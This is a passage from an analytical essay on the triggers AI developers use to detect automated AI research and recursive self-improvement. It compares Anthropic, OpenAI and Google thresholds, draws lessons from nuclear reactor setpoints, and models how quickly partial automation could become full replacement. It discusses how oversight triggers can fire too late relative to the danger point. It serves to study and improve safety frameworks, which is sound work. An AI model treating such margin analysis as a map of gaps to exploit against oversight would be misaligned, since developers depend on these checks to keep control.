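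The historical baseline requires judgement too, because AI's contribution to research grew gradually, with no obvious point at which it became significant. A later cut-off may include years when AI had already sped up progress, which raises the speed needed to meet the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used March 2024 to October 2025 for comparison. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in that period, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well below and well above Anthropic's threshold, and outsiders can't easily narrow it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

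### Does OpenAI's test fire too late?

A fivefold speed-up is easier to recognise than a doubling, but a lot can happen before anyone confirms it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. It takes "several months" to mean six. Six months at five times the 2024 pace equals 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the essay rounds to about three years. All of this progress would happen before the test is met.

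Even this assumes that progress jumps straight from normal speed to fivefold. If the speed rose steadily to fivefold over a year, it would average three times normal, and that year would deliver 36 months of progress. Six more months at fivefold would bring the total to 66 months, or five and a half years, before OpenAI had to halt. Progress would have reached double speed after three months, so a company with a doubling trigger that took a further six months to recognise the change would act after less than two years' worth of progress.

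The reply is that OpenAI's High level is meant to come before Critical. It is a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" and a deadline for significant progress on the preparations for Critical. The speed-based test is also only one of two ways to reach Critical. If a superhuman research scientist arrived before the speed-up, OpenAI would have to halt without waiting for months of data. The speed-based test would then be a backstop for other cases, such as a large team of agents that transforms research even though no single agent is superhuman.

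The essay dismisses the superhuman scientist half of the threshold as too late, since by then AI would already do research better than the best people. That is a bit hasty, because a superhuman scientist could take months to transform a company's research, especially if it had to wait for hardware. But OpenAI doesn't say how it would test for one, so it is hard to know how much warning this half would give.

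The reply shows that OpenAI has a warning before Critical, but not that the halt comes in time. High requires security controls but does not slow research, so acceleration can continue until Critical. OpenAI had placed a model at High by November 2026, and its framework has no self-improvement threshold between the two. Fortune (2026) reported that the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions, by March 2028. If that goes to plan, OpenAI will have about sixteen months from November 2026 to finish the preparations, with no intermediate trigger to show whether they are on schedule.

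The essay also objects that nobody can measure the speed-up well enough. It cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the pace of improvement in training algorithms, which ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The slow end is about three times the fast end, and the essay suggests that uncertainty this large could hide even a fivefold acceleration. That seems overstated if the acceleration lasts for months, but the uncertainty could easily hide a doubling. A developer that lowers the required speed multiple gets an earlier but less certain trigger.

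As an alternative, the essay proposes a halt once an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This would need no baseline for speed, but it would be a work-based threshold, and success on separate tasks might not show how fast a whole company's research is moving. The demand for an independent judge applies to any of the triggers. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation listed no external evaluators.

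OpenAI could remove much of the delay by allowing a forecast to trigger its speed-based test, as Anthropic does. It would then rely on the judgement of forecasters it employs, and would have to stop development if they concluded that the test was met.

### The triggers side by side

In the table, "2025 policy" marks Anthropic's triggers that are no longer in force.

| Trigger | Measures | Fires when | Baseline or cost limit | Can a forecast fire it? | Main precautions |
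|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's checkpoint (2025 policy) | Work | AI does a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software tasks | Time a human expert needs | No | ASL-3 security met or nearly met; tests for higher thresholds |
| OpenAI's High level | Work | AI adds as much as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | No | Security controls |
| Anthropic's entry-level researcher (2025 policy) | Work | AI fully automates a junior remote researcher's job | None | No | ASL-3 security; affirmative case |
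| Google's automation level | Work | AI fully automates "any team" improving AI capabilities | Comparable total cost | No | Security level 4; safety case |
| Anthropic's full replacement | Work | AI can replace all research scientists and engineers | Cost within a factor of five | No | Logging of critical work; alignment tests; outside review |
| OpenAI's Critical level, work-based half | Work | AI is a superhuman research scientist | None | No | Halt to further development |
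| Anthropic's 1,000-fold growth (2025 policy) | Speed | Effective compute grows by two years' worth in one | Average pace, 2018 to 2024 | Yes | Security against states; affirmative case |
| Anthropic's doubling, April 2026 wording | Speed | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Expected rate without AI | Yes | As for full replacement |
| Anthropic's doubling, since July 2026 | Speed | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | The higher of the expected rate without AI and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly | Yes | As for full replacement |
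| Google's acceleration level | Speed | Use of AI has substantially accelerated progress | "Historical rates", with no dates | No | Security level 3; safety case |
| OpenAI's Critical level, speed-based half | Speed | AI causes a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | Pace in 2024 | No | Halt to further development |

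## How nuclear reactors set shutdown points below safety limits

Nuclear engineers have to calculate the margin between a trigger and the danger point, for which the AI frameworks give no figure. A US reactor shuts down automatically when its power, pressure or another measured quantity reaches a preset value, called a setpoint. The operator must be able to show that the shutdown happens early enough to keep the reactor within its safety limits.

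### From safety limit to setpoint

The highest level in the calculation is the safety limit. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the online text of regulation 10 CFR 50.36, defines safety limits as the limits needed to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and get the NRC's permission before restarting it. The regulation also requires automatic protection that corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the limit.

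Engineers simulate accidents to find out how early that protection must act. They assume that shutdown begins when a measurement such as power reaches a certain value, called the analytical limit, and check whether the reactor stays within its safety limits. The NRC's draft guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014) calls analytical limits "surrogate safety limits" because a reactor that stays within them will also stay within the real ones.

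The setpoint is even lower than the analytical limit, to allow for instrument errors in detecting the problem. The accident simulation accounts for what happens after detection, while the reactor is still shutting down.

Operators did not always leave room for instrument error. ISA, a standards body for instrument engineers, describes early setpoints that were equal to the limit in the plant's licence, which left no apparent margin (ISA, 2000). Others were so near the end of an instrument's range that drift could move them past it, and the instrument could then never trigger a shutdown. ISA began reviewing the problem in 1975.

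### Error, drift, delay and overshoot

An operator can choose a setpoint but cannot know exactly when the instrument will respond to it. The NRC's draft expresses this as an equation:

actual trip point = measured setpoint + unknown error

The final guide, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard that requires the allowance for each random error to cover at least 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The confidence requirement is there because engineers estimate errors from a limited number of measurements. When they have few measurements, they need a wider allowance. When they have too few for statistical analysis, they must choose a bounding value and document their reasons.

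Drift is the part of an instrument's error that grows between calibrations. Suppose a sensor drifts by up to 0.25% of its range in six months, and the operator recalibrates it every 24 months. If it always drifts the same way, the total is 4 × 0.25 = 1%. If each six-month change is random and independent, the likely total is only √4 × 0.25 = 0.5%. Doubling the time between calibrations therefore uses up more margin, but how much more depends on why the instrument drifts. The NRC describes a long discussion with industry over which calculation to use.

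A reactor takes time to shut down after it reaches the trip condition. According to *NAPS UFSAR* (2018), the safety analysis report for the North Anna plant in Virginia, the trip signal opens two circuit breakers, either of which cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods. The rods then fall into the core and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction. The report's accident analysis allows for an electronic and mechanical delay before the rods start to fall, and then 2.7 seconds for them to travel about 85% of the way.

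Overshoot is how far the reactor goes past the trip condition before shutdown takes effect. If power rose by one percentage point of full power per second and the rods took three seconds to have any effect, the overshoot would be three points. At ten points per second, it would be thirty. Real overshoot is usually smaller because rods start to work before they reach the bottom, and because hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting. According to the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers a different reactor design, this kind of fuel effect restrains power while the safety system responds.

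Many reactors also trip when power rises too quickly, not just when it reaches a set level. At North Anna, a rapid rise of about 5% of full power triggers this trip. It is a backup to the level-based trips, and the accident analysis does not rely on it.

### North Anna's high-power trip

North Anna estimates reactor power from the neutrons that leak out of the core. The operator's calculations for the high-power trip are in Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010):

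| Level | Percentage of full power |
|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 118 |
| Highest setpoint that instrument error permits | 111.7 |
| Highest acceptable setpoint when staff test the channel | 110 |
| Actual setpoint | 109 |
| Top of the normal operating range | 102 |
| Normal full power | 100 |

Dominion puts the total instrument error at 6.3 points. Subtracting this from the analytical limit of 118 gives 111.7, the highest setpoint it could justify. Dominion chose 109, which leaves 2.7 points spare. The 16 points between normal operation and the analytical limit consist of 6.3 for instrument error, 2.7 in reserve, and 7 to keep ordinary fluctuations from shutting the reactor down.

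The error total is smaller than the sum of its parts. The largest part, worth 5 points, is an allowance for effects outside the instruments that distort the measurement. Drift in the electronics is worth 1.2 points, and several smaller errors come from calibration, test equipment and temperature. Added together, they would come to about 13 points, and the setpoint would have to be below 105%, uncomfortably close to normal operation. But independent errors are unlikely all to reach their maximum in the same direction at once, so Dominion mostly combines them by their squares:

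total error = √(error₁² + error₂² + error₃² + …)

Under this rule, the largest error accounts for most of the total. Eliminating the drift would reduce the total by only about a tenth of a point, so an engineer who wanted a higher setpoint would gain more by reducing the 5-point error.

The 6.3 points do not cover delay or overshoot. In the simulation, shutdown starts at 118%, and the fuel has to survive what follows, including the time the rods take to fall. If the rods fell more slowly, better instruments would not make up for it unless Dominion also redid the accident analysis with a lower analytical limit.

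Staff test the channels regularly to check that the assumed errors are still realistic. At North Anna, a channel fails the test if its setpoint has moved above 110%, even though 110% is still well below the analytical limit. The NRC's draft also treats a large movement in the safe direction as a warning, because the instrument may be faulty or the error calculation may be wrong. It recommends a tolerance wide enough to include 95% of normal changes, so the other 5% would cause false alarms. AI developers could likewise doubt a capability test that suddenly gives much lower scores than expected.

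### Needless shutdowns and voting among sensors

When a reactor shuts down needlessly, its owner loses electricity sales. North Anna's reactors can each produce 2,940 megawatts of heat, of which perhaps a third becomes electricity. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a day's outage at one reactor would cost just under $1.2 million in lost sales. False alarms also carry a safety risk, because an abrupt shutdown stresses equipment and makes operators rely on backup systems.

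Engineers therefore check that the setpoint is far enough above normal operating levels, as well as far enough below the safety limit. *NUMAC Power Range Neutron Monitoring (PRNM) System*, a design calculation for a reactor's power monitors, includes a separate test of whether drift could bring the setpoint down into the normal operating range and cause an unnecessary shutdown.

Raising the setpoint would reduce false trips, but at the cost of margin. Voting avoids this trade-off. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure power, and the reactor shuts down only if at least two of them exceed the setpoint. Suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of giving a false signal in a certain period and a 1% chance of failing to respond to a real emergency, and that the channels fail independently:

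| Arrangement | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance of missing an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of four | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Any two of four | 0.06% | 1 in 250,000 |

Two-out-of-four voting makes both errors much rarer without moving the setpoint. In some plants, a high reading on just one of the four channels also stops further withdrawal of the control rods, which is less disruptive than a shutdown and may keep power from reaching the trip point.

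The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. North Anna's staff calibrate the neutron detectors against a separate measurement of the plant's heat output. If that measurement is wrong, all four channels could be wrong in the same direction, and voting among them would not help. An AI developer that combined four capability tests would have the same problem if all four consisted of short, well-defined coding tasks. A combination of a staff survey, a measurement of human hours and an outside review would probably be better, even if each was less precise.

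### The four emergency classes

Automatic shutdown does not deal with every accident, so plants also have a set of triggers for people. NRC's *Emergency Classification* lists four classes, based on the actual or potential consequences of an event and the response it calls for. Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* calls this a graded response. The first two classes prepare people for an accident that may never happen:

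| Class | Situation | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | A minor problem with no threat to the public | The operator notifies officials, and staff become more watchful |
| Alert | The plant may be less safe, but backup systems still work | The plant activates its emergency facilities, and officials stand ready |
| Site area emergency | Important safety functions have failed or probably will | Monitoring teams deploy, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
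| General emergency | Conditions threaten public safety | Officials probably order protective actions, such as sheltering or evacuation |

A site area emergency can be declared before any radioactivity is released. *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*, from Louisiana's emergency agency GOHSEP, describes it as a stage where a release is possible but should stay below the federal levels for protecting the public. By then, responders have had a chance to reach their posts. Matagorda County in Texas has its officials ready from the earlier alert stage, while telling residents that they are in no danger. A false alarm at the lower levels therefore causes fairly little disruption.

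The classes also come with deadlines. According to NRC training material, the operator has 15 minutes to classify an event once indications of it appear, and another 15 to notify the state and county. The operator must tell the NRC within an hour.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows why the deadlines matter. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as intended. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and a stuck valve was letting cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the core melted. The plant already had its own emergency classes, but staff did not declare a site emergency until almost three hours after the accident began.

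The current four emergency classes came out of the reforms that followed Three Mile Island. They would probably have produced an earlier warning there, because signs of the leak were available long before the declaration, but it is less clear how much earlier. A 15-minute deadline helps only if staff recognise the signs, and the operators had a plausible explanation for their readings. An AI developer could similarly have data showing that a trigger condition had been met and spend months explaining it away.

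### How much of this applies to AI

The most useful idea to borrow from reactors is to make separate allowances for error, delay and overshoot. Better data could reduce the measurement error reflected in the wide range around METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, but it would not shorten the delay in securing a data centre. Overshoot depends on both the delay and the speed of progress, so faster progress can increase it even if the tests and precautions stay the same.

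A developer that treats late detection and response time as one general safety margin could count the same months twice. Suppose it sets its trigger a year before the danger point because its tests might detect the condition up to a year late. It cannot also plan to spend that year building safeguards, because if the tests are a year late, the year will be gone before work starts. If building the safeguards takes six months, the trigger needs to be about 18 months before the danger point to cover the worst case.

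The numbers needed to set a margin are much harder to get for AI. Physicists can calculate how power will rise after a fault, and have good reason to expect hotter fuel to slow the rise. AI research might also slow itself down, for instance if it runs short of computing hardware, but it might speed itself up instead. Reactor operators can test the same type of sensor hundreds of times and record how much it drifts, whereas no company can repeatedly automate its research staff to see how well its trigger works. The NRC's approach to sparse data is still helpful. A developer could choose a pessimistic bound for each part of the margin and publish its reasons, even if it had no basis for a 95% figure.

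Reactor engineers also agree on what they are measuring. They may disagree about whether power is at 108% or 110%, but they agree on what full power is. AI developers have not agreed on whether to measure jobs or speed, or on a baseline for either. Squaring and adding errors cannot resolve this disagreement, because a precise measurement of the wrong quantity can still miss the danger.

The other large difference is that nobody has to decide to drop the control rods. Even a loss of electricity releases them, so a common failure leads to a shutdown. Anthropic's 2025 rule of treating doubtful cases as over the threshold was somewhat similar, but people still had to decide whether a case was doubtful and then act on it, possibly at great cost to their employer. Their deliberation adds to the delay and could easily take longer than the engineering.

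## How much time separates partial from full automation

No physical law gives the time between reaching a low automation threshold and fully replacing human researchers, but it could be short because the research that AI is taking over also determines how fast AI improves. A gap that would last two years at the old pace lasts one year if progress runs at double speed, and about seven and a half months if progress starts at double speed and keeps doubling in speed every six months.

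By the time AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may already be doing most of the work. Cotra estimates that AI must make researchers perhaps ten times as fast to double the overall pace. That is slightly more than the ninefold increase in labour under the square-root rule, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI has taken over at least 90% of the original work. The last tenth is probably the hardest, though, and may include judging which problems are worth working on.

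### The feedback loop

In the basic model of AI improving AI, research makes software more efficient, so a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up if the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this balance as a number, *r*, the returns to software research. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. If *r* is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, the total must quadruple for efficiency to double.

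Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and software efficiency doubles in six months. For the next doubling, the company has twice as many AI researchers, but they have 2^(1/*r*) times as much work to do:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling requires four times as much work, so it takes twice as long. If *r* is 2, it requires only 1.41 times as much work, so it takes 0.71 times as long.

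| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 15 months |
| *r* = 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| *r* = 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 months |

At *r* = 2, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into less than 21 months, so something else would have to limit progress first. Eth and Davidson discuss training time as one possible limit. A company will struggle to double its software efficiency every few weeks if each new model takes months to train.

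This calculation starts from full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that Eth and Davidson also start there, as do Davidson and Houlden in another 2025 paper. Their *r* therefore describes what happens after AI replaces the research staff. Before that, AI must also become able to do more of the tasks.

Tadepalli's model separates efficiency (how much research AI does per chip) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). Each must have returns above 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, while improving only capability forces the company to spread the same chips over more tasks.

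Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. If *r* were 1.07 in the formula above, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before. But the 95% range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last if *r* were 0.45, and a third less time if it were 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

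Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a different test, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. By then, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

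In November, Cotra cited informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold productivity gain. Over the same 16 points, that would be 17% a point, just above the threshold. But the staff were using stronger internal models, so the gain probably spans more than 16 points, which would make the gain per point lower. Self-reported productivity is also weak evidence.

### Modelled time to full replacement

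The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides progress toward full automation into milestones. At the "automated coder" milestone, the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, it would rather rely entirely on AI than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Anthropic's full-replacement trigger probably comes slightly before the second milestone, because its own staff should be easier to replace than those researchers.

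The group shortened its forecasts in November 2026, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. This is near enough to a doubling that their forecasts roughly measure the gap between doubled progress and full replacement:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | Months from November 2026 |
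|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | 3 |
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 |
| Each point on the capability index keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 | 8 or 13 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | About 12 |
| Trend in productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | About 19 |

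AI could outperform top experts at virtually all tasks soon after the superhuman researcher arrives. Lifland and colleagues do not expect the superhuman researcher until 2027, but they put the chance of reaching the later milestone before 2028 at 35–65%.

The methods in the table are not fully independent, since most rely on data from one company, and some on its employees' impressions of their own productivity. The full model also has a poor recent record. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%. The model underestimated acceleration that time, but the error is a reason to distrust its next prediction in either direction. The three-month figure is especially fragile because it increases when Lifland and colleagues also require the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

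Other forecasts are similar. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

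The gap can be short even if *r* is not above 1. The extrapolations of research judgement, automation and reported productivity all put the superhuman researcher 8 to 19 months away, without including any further speed-up from AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does.

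### What could make the gap longer

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a company gets ten times as much research labour but no more computing power for experiments, and that labour and computing power start out equally important. How much its research output grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. Output grows 4.3-fold at an elasticity of 2, 3.2-fold at 1, and only 1.8-fold at 0.5, where no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

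Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two were substitutes (an elasticity above 1) in their baseline version, but complements (below 1) in a version that accounted for the growing size of the leading models.

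Size could matter because a company whose models take ten times as much compute to train can run only a tenth as many full-scale experiments on the same chips. How much of a problem this is depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. Four companies' records are probably not enough to settle that, especially since they come mostly from a period when people did nearly all the research.

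AI systems that do research also need the same chips as the experiments they run. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. OpenAI later reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders internally grew 100-fold in six months. That growth cannot continue for long, because a share above 1% cannot grow another 100-fold.

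Some research tasks may also resist automation. How much they slow everything else depends on whether extra work on the automated tasks can make up for them. Amdahl's law allows for none of this, so automating 80% of the work gives at most a fivefold speed-up. Tadepalli allows for some, and the ceiling becomes

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − share automated)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Using Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating 80% could give a speed-up of about 60-fold if AI labour were unlimited.

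That seems to suggest a shorter gap, but it also means that progress could double earlier in the automation process. The tenfold speed-up of researchers that Cotra associates with doubled progress could come when AI does only about 60% of the tasks. AI would then have to take over the remaining 40% to get from doubled progress to full replacement, compared with at most 10% under Amdahl's law.

Research judgement is the task most likely to resist automation, but AI seems to be improving at it. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than setting the direction for a research programme.

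Progress could also speed up and then slow down before AI has replaced all human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which even the best programmer can only double. They also describe a case where training depends on two processes and AI speeds up only one. If the two cost the same at first, total costs can fall by at most half. A company in this position might see its rate of progress double, then slow again once AI had made the easy improvements.

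Even a steady doubling gets harder to maintain. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, so progress would eventually have to wait for more chips. This matters less over a year than over several, because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Shortages of power or money, or local opposition, could slow that growth. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

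METR's November assessment gives some evidence on whether these limits have taken effect. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how hard METR tested each one. Much of the public evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

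Davidson argues that the speed-up already rules out the strongest claims about how much computing power limits research. If labour could never more than double research output, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, AI could hardly have doubled overall progress, since by Cotra's estimate that requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. But a limit that takes effect at five or ten times the old pace would not have shown up yet, and Davidson considers this kind of bottleneck the most plausible.

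### A range of 6 to 24 months

The AI Futures Project's forecasts can be converted into an amount of progress still needed. If research judgement keeps improving at today's doubled pace and reaches the superhuman level in 8 months, about 16 months of progress at the old pace remain. The trend in staff reports, at about 19 months, implies closer to 40. The time this takes then depends on what happens to the speed:

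| Progress still needed, at the old pace | Speed keeps doubling every six months | Speed stays at double | Speed falls back to normal over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 40 months | 10 months | 20 months | 34 months |

A reasonable range for the gap between doubled progress and full replacement is therefore 6 to 24 months. The AI Futures Project's three-month result is possible, but the model that produced it has a poor recent record. The gap could reach 34 months, but only if the remaining tasks are hard and AI's contribution fades.

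The estimate depends most on how difficult the remaining tasks are. If progress stays at double speed, the gap is a year longer with 40 months' worth of progress remaining than with 16. Whether progress keeps accelerating matters almost as much when a lot remains, but changes the gap by only a few months when little remains.

The value of *r* matters less over such a short period. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the first two together take about 11 months when *r* is 1.2 and about 13 months when it is 0.8. The difference becomes large only over many doublings, most of which would come after full replacement.

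All these figures, like the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, assume that developers do not deliberately slow their research. These figures also start from November 2026. If AI had already doubled the pace of research by the summer, the gap is a few months longer, but those months had passed before METR published its estimate.

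## Calculating how far below the danger point a trigger must sit

If full replacement is the danger point, a developer whose trigger fires when progress doubles has roughly 6 to 20 months to respond, or somewhat longer if progress later slows. Whether that is enough depends on how long the response takes and how far AI advances in the meantime. The developer can use these two quantities to calculate the margin the trigger needs.

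### The formula

When a trigger condition becomes true, the developer may not find out until its next assessment. It then has to decide what the result means, and after that it has to build the precautions and check that they work:

response time = gap between assessments + time to decide + time to put precautions in place

The margin should include the whole gap between assessments because the condition could become true the day after one. The average delay before the next assessment would be only half the gap, but a margin based on that average would be too small about half the time.

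AI keeps improving during the response. A month at double speed uses up two months of baseline progress, meaning the progress AI would make in two months at the old pace. The margin is therefore the speed multiple added up over the response time, plus an allowance for tests that detect the condition late:

required margin = ∫ *s*(*t*) d*t* + allowance for measurement error

Here *s*(*t*) is the speed multiple *t* months into the response, and the integral runs from 0 to the full response time. If the speed is constant, the integral is the speed multiplied by the response time.

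### How long each step takes

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an extra analysis within 30 days. This rule helps only after someone has noticed the greater risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposed legal framework, which would require a report at least every six months.

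Testing more often can make each test less reliable. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months, and the company missed one of these deadlines by three days, according to its own review (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Halving the interval between tests may therefore reduce the required margin by less than it seems, since a rushed test needs a larger allowance for error.

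A month is a reasonable estimate for the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that testing and the decision should ideally take about a month from when a model became notably more capable. The current policy adds an outside review if a model has crossed the automation threshold and the public risk report is heavily redacted. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Waiting for their comments could add five weeks, although Anthropic does not yet require itself to wait.

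The precautions take the longest to put in place. The best-documented case is Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic announced them in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) and activated them 20 months later, when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Twenty months is probably longer than the work required, because Anthropic had no model that clearly needed the safeguards during that time and so faced no emergency deadline. In October 2024 it published more detailed plans and noted that many of the security measures were already in place. It activated the safeguards seven months later. A developer starting from nothing would presumably need more than seven months, but could need fewer than 20 if it treated the work as urgent.

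Protection against states is harder, and Anthropic expected even ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its employees. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly "SL4" on the security scale from the research organisation RAND, so that even well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states, would be unlikely to steal a model. Anthropic does not estimate how long this would take. By April 2026 it had launched what it calls "moonshot" research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, so some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

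### A worked example

Suppose a developer assesses its models every three months, takes one month to decide, and needs eight months to put precautions in place. The eight months are an assumption, close to the seven that Anthropic took after publishing its detailed plans. The response time is 12 months, and the margin depends on how fast AI progresses during those months:

| Speed of progress during the response | Required margin, in months of baseline progress | Same margin in effective compute, at 9-fold baseline growth |
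|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 9-fold |
| Double | 24 | 81-fold |
| Rises exponentially from 2 to 5 times normal | About 39 | About 1,300-fold |

In the last row, the average speed is (5 − 2) / ln(5 / 2) ≈ 3.27 times normal, so 12 months produce 3.27 × 12 ≈ 39 months of progress at normal speed. The speed doubles about every nine months, slower than the six-month doubling used earlier to estimate the gap before full replacement.

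When progress accelerates, the end of the response costs the most. The first month uses up about two months of baseline progress and the twelfth uses up almost five. Saving a month anywhere in the process removes that last, expensive month, so a faster decision is worth as much as faster construction. There is just less time to save, as the effect of halving each input shows:

| Change to the accelerating example | Required margin |
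|---|---|
| No change | 39 months |
| Decide in two weeks instead of a month | 37 |
| Assess every six weeks instead of every three months | 32 |
| Speed doubles every 18 months instead of every nine | 30 |
| Put precautions in place in four months instead of eight | 22 |
| Start from normal speed instead of double | 20 |

The starting speed has slightly more effect than construction time, but a developer can change it only by slowing its research or choosing a trigger that fires earlier. Construction time is also the least certain input. If the precautions took 20 months, as ASL-3 did from announcement to activation, the margin would be 48 months at a constant double speed and almost 140 months on the accelerating path. The longer margin depends on progress reaching more than 12 times its normal speed, which a shortage of hardware might well prevent, but even 48 months is twice the original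 24.

### Adding measurement error

The measurement allowance is easy to get wrong when progress is accelerating. A developer might set its trigger at doubled progress but use tests that don't show a doubling until progress has actually tripled. An error of this size is plausible, since METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic had a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

On the accelerating path, progress takes about five months to speed up from 2 to 3 times normal, and AI makes 13 months of baseline progress in that time. Over the 12-month response, the speed rises from 3 to 7.5 times normal, and AI makes another 59 months of progress. The margin therefore has to be 72 months. Adding 13 to the original 39 would give only 52, because the 39 assumes that the response starts at double speed.

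Reactor engineers avoid this mistake by starting their accident simulations at the analytical limit instead of the setpoint. An AI developer could do the same by calculating the response from the latest point at which its tests might detect the condition, then adding the progress AI could make before that point. If the speed of progress is constant, the order makes no difference.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

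Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute of the capability level it was worried about, and to test after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This remaining margin let training continue while staff finished testing.

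The buffer converts to months in the same way as the speed multiple, by dividing logarithms:

months of baseline progress = 12 × log(6) / log(9) ≈ 10

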